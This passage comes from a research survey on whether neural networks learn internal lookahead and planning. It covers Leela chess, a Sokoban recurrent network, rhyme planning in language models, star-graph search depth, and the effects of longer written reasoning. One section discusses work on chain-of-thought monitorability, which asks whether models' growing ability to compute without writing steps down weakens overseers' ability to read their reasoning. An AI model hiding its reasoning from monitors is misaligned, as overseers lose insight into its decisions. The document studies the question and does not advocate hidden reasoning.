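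The effect is largest when the opponent recaptures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere, and it is weak when the player's next move goes to the square the opponent has just moved to. This fits the expectation that training extends lookahead sooner along forced lines, though the selection of puzzles also favours such lines.

The head in layer 12 responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in plies 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so Leela doesn't seem to have a separate rule for each distance. But this head matters more for checkmates and another matters more in other positions, so Leela may have several specialised forms of lookahead instead of one general procedure. Cruz also could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

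To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz chose 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third ply's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Later moves in each line therefore affect the choice between them, which is a simple form of internal search. However, positions with two about equally likely first moves are unusual.

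Neither study found much direct effect from the opponent's reply when it lands on a different square from the other moves, although Cruz could extract information about it with probes. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in their puzzles. A minimax program would compare all the replies, but nobody has shown that Leela does anything similar.

### When later layers override the answer

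In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the result to the part of the network that selects moves. In many puzzles, the network would have chosen the correct move if it had stopped at a middle layer, but its final choice was wrong.

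Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. They kept only puzzles where the network finds the rest of the winning line when given the first move. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. In 97% of them, the network's value estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move it chooses.

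Lookahead still works in these puzzles. The third ply's square has an unusually large effect, and a probe can identify the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle, setting the key number in the layer-12 head to zero cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so lookahead was supporting the correct move, but too weakly to decide the output.

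Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the forgetting, because the last layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test this, they made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

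This is good evidence that cautious preferences contribute to the failures, but the change also helps in other ways. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved over a third of those that the original hadn't solved at any layer. Puzzles reward attacking moves, so making the network more aggressive would probably raise its score even where lookahead had not found the answer. The modified network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that the original had solved.

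The training objective doesn't explain the override either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the correct move, but they probably never occurred in training. Safe play presumably lowered the loss on the positions that did occur, and the network applies the same preference in these puzzles, where safe play is wrong.

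### Sokoban: plans on a map of the board

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC, a recurrent network for such tasks. Before every action, the network runs the same three layers three times. It keeps the results for the next action, so it can continue working on a plan across actions. It learned from rewards, without a search program or a separate model of the game.

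The first signs of planning came from the network's behaviour. Researchers can make it stand still for several steps at the start of a puzzle, which gives it extra time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that six of these thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate drops slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain is larger in puzzles with longer solutions.

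Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Another predicted which direction the player would next step onto the square from. Both were far more accurate than probes that read the board directly.

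Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, which formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate during the thinking steps, so the network was using the extra time to improve its plan.

Bush and colleagues then edited the network's plan in 400 puzzles designed to have a short and a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They changed the activations so that they represented the short route as unused and the first square of the long route as pointing along that route. In puzzles where the player had two routes, editing the last layer made it take the long one 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In puzzles where a box had two routes, the edit worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

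Bush and colleagues also argue that planning requires evaluating the plan. Their evidence for this is less systematic and comes mainly from examples. In one, the network forms a route that doesn't work, then replaces it with a longer one that does.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each corresponding to the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers represent future movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can therefore read much of the plan without a probe.

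To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Doing this to only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a route from both ends. It applies the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels mark the first push next to a box and the last push next to a target. Others, called plan-extension kernels, extend the route one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target.

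Suppose a box has to move six squares to the right along an open row. The plan needs six arrows pointing right, and the network starts with the first and the last. One round of extension adds the second and fifth, and another adds the third and fourth. Extending the plan only from the box would take five rounds. Separate, weaker kernels add turns, so a route continues straight where it can.

When a route reaches a wall, the network puts a negative number there. The plan-extension kernels then carry negative numbers back along the route, erasing it. This process, called pruning, lets the network backtrack to an earlier junction and try another route.

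In one puzzle, a route growing backward from the target went straight up at a junction, turned at a wall, and then hit another wall. Negative numbers spread back along this branch and weakened it at the junction. A different branch then grew from the junction and joined the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers positive, the network kept a route that went through the wall.

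They repeated this test on cases from 512 puzzles. Making the negative number positive prevented the pruning in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant parts of the plan, but in only 48.9% for channels for the near future, partly because negative numbers have other uses there.

If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and only the route with the higher number stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. Other channels copy the chosen route to compute where the player has to walk, and a final group of channels selects the next step.

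A textbook search usually stores the positions it has reached, expands them one by one and compares the resulting plans using a separate score, such as their length. The Sokoban network instead extends many routes at the same time on one map, without keeping a list of complete positions. The same numbers record each route and determine whether the network keeps it.

The network usually picks short routes because they connect first, not because it measures their length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting it with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 steps long, each missing its last two steps. The network chose the longer one. The routes also fade with distance, so the network fails on some large boards, although strengthening the kernels let it solve a 40×40 puzzle.

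Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a mesa-optimizer. It builds, discards and chooses between routes, and the numbers in its path channels work somewhat like scores. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an objective represented inside the network. This network's preference for short routes comes only from how fast routes grow, so whether it qualifies depends on how broadly one defines "objective".

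The explanation doesn't cover what makes the network switch from one box to another. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

### Language models: choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that when their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it chooses the rhyme for the second line before it reaches the end of that line, and writes towards it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

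Before the model wrote the second line, its activations contained a representation of "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so both the rhyme and the words before it changed. They could also make the line end with a word that didn't fit, such as "green", by inserting that word's representation.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) adds that representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. So the model had two candidates available, but this doesn't show that it worked out a line for each before choosing. The evidence also comes from a small number of examples in one model that outside researchers can't examine.

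Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference between activations after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line in models of all sizes, and also changed earlier words in that line. One model's second line went from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

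To check whether the earlier words lead to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal. But a couplet's topic might also make some rhymes more likely. For example, a line about night could easily end in "light" without any planning.

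Other studies found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a later word and shapes the words before it. They found such plans in a simple task with Qwen-3 models, using models of up to 14 billion weights in their main experiments. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant", so the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has not yet written. Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening it had the opposite effect.

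Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen-3 models to end a couplet with a different rhyme, but they found little sign that the models chose earlier words to lead up to it. They compared second lines written with this steering to the original second lines, leaving out the last word of each. While still being steered, the model was about equally likely to finish either line with the new rhyme. In most cases, the models seem to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line as the second line nears its end. They did use a few representations to plan for short phrases such as "in the night".

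Ma and Rui's experiments help explain the disagreement. In 14 models from three families, probes could predict the second rhyming word from the activations at the line break, with clearer results in larger models. But patching those activations changed the rhyme substantially in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the best layer. In nearly all the others, changing the first line's last word affected the rhyme, but patching the line break activations had almost no effect.

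Those models can store information about the rhyme at the line break and still retrieve the first line's last word when they generate the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues could intervene at either place, so success in their experiment doesn't always mean that a model had already chosen its rhyme. Ma and Rui's results for Gemma-3-27B are closer to what Anthropic reported, but their patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts.

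Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, planned ahead in some cases but not in others. Given the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but representations of "habit" affected the output only just before that word. The model sometimes planned in programming tasks. In one task, it had to sort a list by the item numbered 1 in each entry, and a representation of that "1" was already active when it wrote a comma several tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and left out the sorting rule.

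These results show that planning can vary between models that write equally good rhymes, and between tasks within one model. They don't show the upper limit of what language models can plan, because these open models are much weaker than the strongest current systems.

### Comparing the systems

The distances in the table measure different things. In chess, the players alternate plies, and each ply usually offers many choices. A Sokoban route may include many steps along a corridor. One future word in a couplet contains much less information than a future chess position.

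| System | How far ahead | Does it compare alternatives? | Does lookahead control the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, chess | Third ply clearly, fifth in many types of puzzle, seventh weakly | Yes, between two first moves in selected puzzles | Often, but later layers override it in thousands of puzzles |
| DRC, Sokoban | About 10 to 50 steps | Yes, between routes | Largely: edits to the last layer's plan worked in 81–99% of test puzzles |
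| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | The end of the next line | Represents two rhyme words, but no evidence that it compares the resulting lines | Yes, in a few examples |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | The end of the next line | Not tested | Patching the line break changed the rhyme 63% of the time |
| Qwen-3 14B, short sentences and couplets | Usually the next word or a short phrase | Not tested | Yes for "a" or "an"; mostly only the final rhyme in couplets |
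| Gemma-2-2B, code and couplets | Several tokens in some code, none in the carrot couplet | Not tested | In some programming tasks |

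## Does internal lookahead grow smoothly with training and model size?

If training rewarded every small increase in lookahead, a network should look further ahead as training continues, and larger networks should look further than smaller ones. The most detailed record of lookahead growing during training comes from Sokoban.

### In Sokoban, planning appears early

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC network for two billion steps, where each step is one action in a puzzle. Throughout training, they compared how many puzzles the network solved when it acted immediately and when it first stood still for eight steps. The difference measures how much the network gains from extra time to compute.

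Most of this gain appeared in the first 70 million steps of training, or 3.5% of the total. It then kept growing on hard puzzles but slowly shrank on medium ones. In the finished network, six extra steps produce a net gain of 4.7 points on medium puzzles. The network solves 6.9% of these puzzles only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them.

Bush and colleagues found that readable plans emerged in the activations of their own DRC network at the same stage of training as this gain.

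The gain doesn't track the number of puzzles solved. The table uses figures from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which compares the recurrent network with a non-recurrent one that has more than twice as many weights. Both networks trained only on ordinary puzzles.

| Training steps | Recurrent, ordinary puzzles | Recurrent, medium | Non-recurrent, ordinary | Non-recurrent, medium |
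|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

After 100 million steps, the recurrent network already solved 95% of ordinary puzzles. Its success rate on medium puzzles then rose by 29 percentage points, while the benefit of extra time on those puzzles shrank.

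Part of that fall may have happened only because fewer unsolved puzzles remained. If extra time always let the network solve a fifth of the medium puzzles it would otherwise fail, the gain would drop from 10 percentage points to 5 between the first row and the last, even with no change in how well the network planned.

Another possible cause is that the network learned to take extra time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every action carries a 0.1-point penalty. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removes about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the network usually made exactly the same moves afterward. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the network also developed better rules of thumb, so it needed to think in fewer puzzles and could tell which ones.

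The hard puzzles give better evidence that planning itself improved. The network still failed 57% of them at the end of training, so it had plenty of room to improve. Extra time helped it more and more on these puzzles as training went on, even though they are rare in the ordinary training set.

The early rise takes 70 million steps, or about 14,000 rounds of training, so it is more gradual than it looks on a graph of two billion steps. Sokoban also suits gradual learning because the network earns one point for each box it puts on a target and ten more for finishing, so a plan that works for a single box raises its reward.

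### A shortcut that hides the plan

A training task can also give almost no credit for part of a plan. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model receives a list of the links, the start and a target at the end of one branch, and must write the path from start to target.

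Suppose one branch runs 5–8–2–9 and the other runs 5–1–7–4. If the target is 4, the answer is 5, 1, 7, 4. To choose between 8 and 1 after 5, the model has to trace the links back from 4 to 7 and from 7 to 1.

But in ordinary next-word training, the model sees the correct earlier words when it predicts each later one. Once it sees the 1, it can look up the link from 1 to 7, and then the link from 7 to 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues.

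The cheat also removes the easier predictions through which the model could learn to plan. Without the cheat, the model could learn to predict 7 by tracing one link back from the target, and then 1 by tracing two. With it, the model can predict 7 without tracing anything, and only the first choice still depends on the whole chain. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that this first choice then gets too little training signal. On graphs with two branches, *The Factorization Curse* (2024) shows that standard next-word training stays at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

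To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the visible answer with a repeated blank symbol, so that the model had nothing to copy. This helped in some cases. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats this result as further evidence for the explanation, but notes that the method did not work consistently. Even with the shortcut blocked, the model still has to discover the chain.

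### How many hidden steps does training discover?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node on the path. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth (the number of links between start and target), so it could not learn from shorter cases. They started with three links because two require no lookahead, as the answer is the node next to the target.

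A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model passed without writing out any steps.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | Further training | 5 |
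| GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The larger Qwen model has 20,000 times as many weights as the small transformer and was also pretrained on a huge amount of text, but it discovered only two more steps. Size helped much more with handling additional branches. The small transformer failed on three-link graphs with ten branches, while the 7-billion-weight model solved them all.

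A model first learned to name any neighbour of the starting point, which only brought it up to the guessing rate. It then either jumped to perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs without learning to solve new ones. The period at the guessing rate is the plateau from the earlier loss schedules, and at greater depths the models never got past it.

Yet the models could carry out longer searches than they could learn on their own. Some models trained on shallower graphs beat guessing at up to eight links, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight links never did. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out each step back from the target, the models solved graphs of 20 links after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to handle six links internally on graphs with two branches by gradually removing the written steps. This was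 twice the depth it had learned on its own.

Small networks learn to search much further ahead when they are trained on a mixture of depths. According to Xu and colleagues, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on both short and long graph searches. These networks searched at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single forward pass. The graphs differed, so the comparison is loose, but the mixture seems to have added more depth than a 20,000-fold increase in size. This result also agrees with the earlier theoretical finding that easy cases can make a long chain learnable.

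Ordinary text also mixes short and long problems, so language model training is more like Saparov's experiment than Xu's. GPT-5.4 had this advantage but still reached only five links without examples. However, star graphs are artificial and lack the local clues that often help in real problems. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026.

### Do networks run out of layers?

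A network that follows one link per layer can't follow more links than it has layers. But on a star graph, a network could instead work from every node at once and join stretches of path in parallel, like the network in the earlier proof about chains of lookups. Eight layers would then be enough to follow 128 links.

The small transformer had eight layers, so a lack of layers wasn't what stopped it at three links. Adding layers, widening them and adding attention heads didn't help. When it succeeded on graphs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the links between the target and the start, so it seems to have traced the path backwards instead of joining stretches in parallel.

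A forum comment on the Leela work suggested that chess networks may hit a similar limit. The commenter noted that the DeepMind transformer tested by Ruoss and colleagues seemed to stop improving at about eight layers, and took this as a sign that deeper lookahead is hard for such networks to learn. If so, playing strength should level off where internal lookahead stops growing.

But if the network had too few layers, adding more should help, so a plateau of this kind would not show a shortage of layers. The network has probably failed to learn a use for the extra layers, as happened on the star graphs, or has little left to gain from the task.

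According to the same comment, this would mean that the steady gains of the Hex networks Jones trained either end where lookahead stops growing or already include the benefit of lookahead. The gains continued until play was nearly perfect, but better pattern recognition could have produced them without deeper lookahead.

### What looping changes

A recurrent or looped network runs the same layers several times, so it can perform more successive steps than it has layers. This may also make longer lookahead easier to learn, because the network can learn how to follow a link once and then reuse that operation, instead of learning it again in every layer.

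The DRC network has only three layers but performs nine successive steps of computation before each action, and each turn it spends standing still (a "thinking step") adds nine more. After researchers modified its output to let it play on larger boards, it needed 128 thinking steps to solve one puzzle, or more than 1,000 passes through a layer.

But on most of the outside puzzle collections tested, going beyond two to four thinking steps helped little. The network solved one puzzle with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

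Recurrence doesn't clearly give the network a special advantage on harder puzzles either. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted success on harder puzzles against success on ordinary ones and found that the recurrent and non-recurrent networks follow the same curve. In the table, the two networks do nearly equally well on medium puzzles when both solve 95.4% of ordinary ones, but the recurrent network is seven points ahead when both solve 97.9%. With only 1,000 ordinary test puzzles, that difference is weak evidence. The clearer benefit of recurrence is that the network learned faster.

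Leading language models may already use looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI built its Astra model as a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this, but said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If each step of lookahead takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the depth can at most roughly double the number of steps. On problems that a network can solve by joining sequences of steps in parallel, the same increase could let it look much further ahead.

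### Answering without written reasoning

Within one family of language models, planning develops more gradually than on star graphs. Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on their "a" or "an" task. The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle two correctly chose "an" more often as size increased, and only the largest did so more than 80% of the time.

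The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had representations of the coming noun but used them unreliably. When they failed to choose "an", far fewer of these representations were active than when they succeeded. Part of a planning mechanism can exist, and help in some cases, without working dependably. However, the comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't show the order in which any one model learned these abilities.

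Broader tests measure how well models solve problems when they must answer immediately. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that all developers use perplexity to measure progress.

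draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for a strong correlation. This is the best evidence for steady growth in what models can compute without writing it down. OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture improve the ability, so better prediction isn't the only cause.

The study aimed to find out whether people will still be able to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for that. They are a still weaker guide to lookahead, because a model can improve on these tests without looking further ahead. It may remember the answer to a sub-problem that it previously had to work out, or it may carry out several successive steps, as in arithmetic, without considering any future move or word.

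The model may also carry out the same number of steps more reliably. The next table shows how often it would get the right answer if every step had to succeed and errors at different steps were independent.

| Reliability of each step | 1-step problems | 3-step problems | 7-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 48% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 70% |
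| 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

When reliability rises from 80% to 95%, the score on seven-step problems more than triples, although the model attempts no more steps than before.

Comparing scores with and without written reasoning doesn't fully separate internal computation from written computation either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school maths problems often follow invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. In those cases, the model may have computed part of the answer internally or reached it by luck.

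### What a smooth average can hide

A broad score can rise smoothly even if each ability it measures arrives suddenly. Suppose a test has equal numbers of 100 kinds of problem, and a model learns each kind at a different moment, going from no correct answers to all correct. The average score then rises one percentage point at a time. The steady relation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning could be made up of many such jumps.

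Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see a late jump where reliability grew steadily. In the table above, this would happen if they tested only seven-step problems. It is unlikely to explain the failures on star graphs, because Xu and colleagues counted any result detectably better than guessing as a success, so even modest reliability should have shown up. At six links, none of the models given further training at that depth met this standard.

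Even there, the score counted some partly successful searches as complete failures. When the 7-billion-weight Qwen model was tested on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. It had started tracing back from the target but stopped too early.

Averages can also hide opposite trends. As training continued, the Sokoban network's gain from extra time grew on hard puzzles and shrank on medium ones. Pooling the two sets would have partly cancelled out these trends, and the gain could have looked almost constant after the first 70 million steps.

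## What can returns to depth forecast about learned planning?

Because averages can hide opposite trends, a useful forecast covers one task and one extra step of lookahead at a time. It needs three estimates:

1. How much the step improves decisions with the evaluation the network already has. Researchers can let an outside search program use the network's own value estimates, search one step further than the network looks by itself, and count how many more decisions match the training targets.
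2. What share of training cases turn on that step.
3. How many layers the step takes, and how much the loss would fall if the network used those layers to recognise patterns instead.

The expected gain is the first estimate multiplied by the second. Lookahead should grow if this gain is larger than the gain from pattern recognition. The table uses invented numbers for a chess network in which another ply takes two layers.

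| Next ply | Gain where the ply matters | Share of positions | Overall gain | Gain from better patterns | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 40 points | 3% | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | Lookahead grows |
| Fifth, with a better evaluation | 15 points | 3% | 0.45 points | 0.5 points | Lookahead stops at four plies |
| Eighth | 40 points | 0.4% | 0.16 points | 0.5 points | Lookahead stops at seven plies |

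A better evaluation leaves fewer mistakes for the fifth ply to correct. Searching to the eighth ply would help just as much in positions where it affects the decision, but those positions are too rare.

These estimates cover three of the four premises behind the argument for steady deepening. The fourth is that a partly built step already helps. Outside search can't show whether this is true, but it is more likely if the training data mixes short and long cases.

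Researchers can roughly estimate, before any training, how easily a network will learn a task from rewards. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines a task's effective horizon as roughly how many steps ahead a program must search to find the best action, if it judges the positions it reaches by playing on at random. The study covered 155 video games, game levels and small mazes. In 104 of them, looking one step ahead was enough. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found a perfect policy within five million training steps in 77% of those 104, but in only 29% of the other 51. The measure predicts fairly well how easily training succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the trained network looks ahead.

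### Forecasts for three tasks

In chess, overlooking a single reply can lose a piece, so looking ahead each of the first few plies corrects many mistakes. Fewer positions need each further ply, and a 15-layer network has little room left to compute it. Lookahead should therefore grow slowly as networks get deeper, mainly along forced lines. In a 30-layer network like Leela with the same kind of training, the seventh ply should clearly affect the choice of first move in positions full of checks and recaptures. In quiet positions, that choice should still depend mostly on learned patterns. This forecast is wrong if the seventh ply remains as hard to detect as it is now, or if lookahead grows just as fast in quiet positions.

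In Sokoban, one bad push can make the whole puzzle unsolvable, so a step of lookahead that prevents it is very valuable. Such traps are common, and a recurrent network can reuse its layers for every step. Lookahead should therefore appear early and reach far. The DRC network's results fit this forecast, but they were known before it was made, so they are a weak test. A better test would let the player pull boxes as well as push them. The player could then undo a bad push in a few moves, so a network trained under the new rules should plan less far ahead and gain less from extra thinking time.

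In Cheetah, one of the tasks with simulated bodies, the runner earns a reward for its speed at every moment. A better stride raises that reward almost immediately, so a network can learn good movements with little or no lookahead. It should need more lookahead if researchers add gaps in the ground where arriving too fast lowers the runner's reward.

Before their MuZero experiments, Hamrick and colleagues similarly expected deeper search to help learning most in games like Go and Sokoban. They ranked the tasks well but did not anticipate that a two-step search would already do reasonably well in both games.

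### Why a forecast can miss in either direction

A forecast is too high if the network's evaluation improves faster than expected. The network may then recognise a trap it would otherwise have had to calculate, as in the table's second row. In the Hex experiments, training could similarly substitute for search.

The forecast is too low if a new architecture, such as a looped network, reduces the resources needed for each step. The third estimate would then fall even though the task had not changed.

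A network may also use lookahead it learned on another task. A language model that learns to plan several steps ahead in programming might do the same in a negotiation, even if training never rewarded it for planning there. To account for this, researchers would have to count the cases where lookahead helps across all of the model's training data. There is little evidence on how far such a skill transfers. Star-graph models could search somewhat deeper than the graphs they trained on, but the task was the same. Hamrick and colleagues found that planning helped MuZero with slightly unfamiliar mazes but did not produce strong generalisation by itself.

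### Where will added depth be built?

A language model can write down intermediate steps, so its number of layers doesn't limit the length of its reasoning. Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, improves them mainly by helping them use longer outputs productively. According to the summary of his argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), this training needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute at answering time. Epoch AI replies that this estimate is based on limited data, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

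When a task requires exact bookkeeping, running an outside program works better than reasoning in writing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles that required rearranging items with a fixed set of operations. Depending on the model, models using only written reasoning solved 17–42% of the puzzles, while models that could also run outside tools solved 76–94%.

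The error rate per operation seems to rise as the written solution gets longer. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten operations, which would correspond to an error rate of about 2.5% per operation. At that rate, it would have solved 47% of puzzles that needed 30 operations and 28% of those that needed 50, but it solved 34% and fewer than 10%.

Models that can write text or call outside programs will therefore probably add new steps of lookahead there first. A chess network that must move after one forward pass can use neither. Lookahead first done in text can later move into the weights, as when Xu and colleagues taught a small transformer a longer search by gradually removing its written steps.

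### Does longer written reasoning improve answers?

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. One kind of question began with "You have an apple and an orange", added an irrelevant probability puzzle, and then asked for the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without written reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. Irrelevant code lowered its accuracy to about 80%.

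In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, several models relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the models a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

Longer reasoning did not always lower accuracy. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate on the questions with program code, and Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic tests.

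*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* measured the effect of reasoning length by telling the model how much to reason and, in separate experiments, by sampling five answers to each question and comparing the shorter ones with the longer ones. A reader of a forum post about the paper objected that confusion could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar explanation, in which a model starts on a flawed path and then struggles to recover.

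This objection is strong for the comparison of sampled answers, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. Its accuracy did not fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. But the objection can't explain why Claude Opus 4 did worse when they told it to reason more, because that instruction didn't depend on whether the model was confused.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, instead followed individual answers by cutting off the written reasoning after each step and making the model answer from what it had so far. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average, mostly on questions about images.

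No real model can stop this way, because doing so requires the correct answer. The method also counts lucky guesses. Random guessing among four options at ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time. But models went from a correct answer to a wrong one more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what lucky guessing would produce.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) suggests that such losses are uncommon. Across six models, most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, losses became more common relative to gains.

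The effect also depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that eight open models all did better with shorter answers on easy problems. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long answers and 22% of its short ones, while R1 was right in 48% of its long answers and 61% of its short ones. The paper attributes this difference to the models' training. It compared answers whose lengths varied naturally, so models writing more when they are confused may explain part of the result.

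Newer models can often use much more computation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six leading models far larger token budgets than usual:

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
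| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro came from less than twice the budget, so it is weak evidence about larger increases. Scores on HealthBench barely improved with more than 600 times the budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the others, though that test had only 12 problems.

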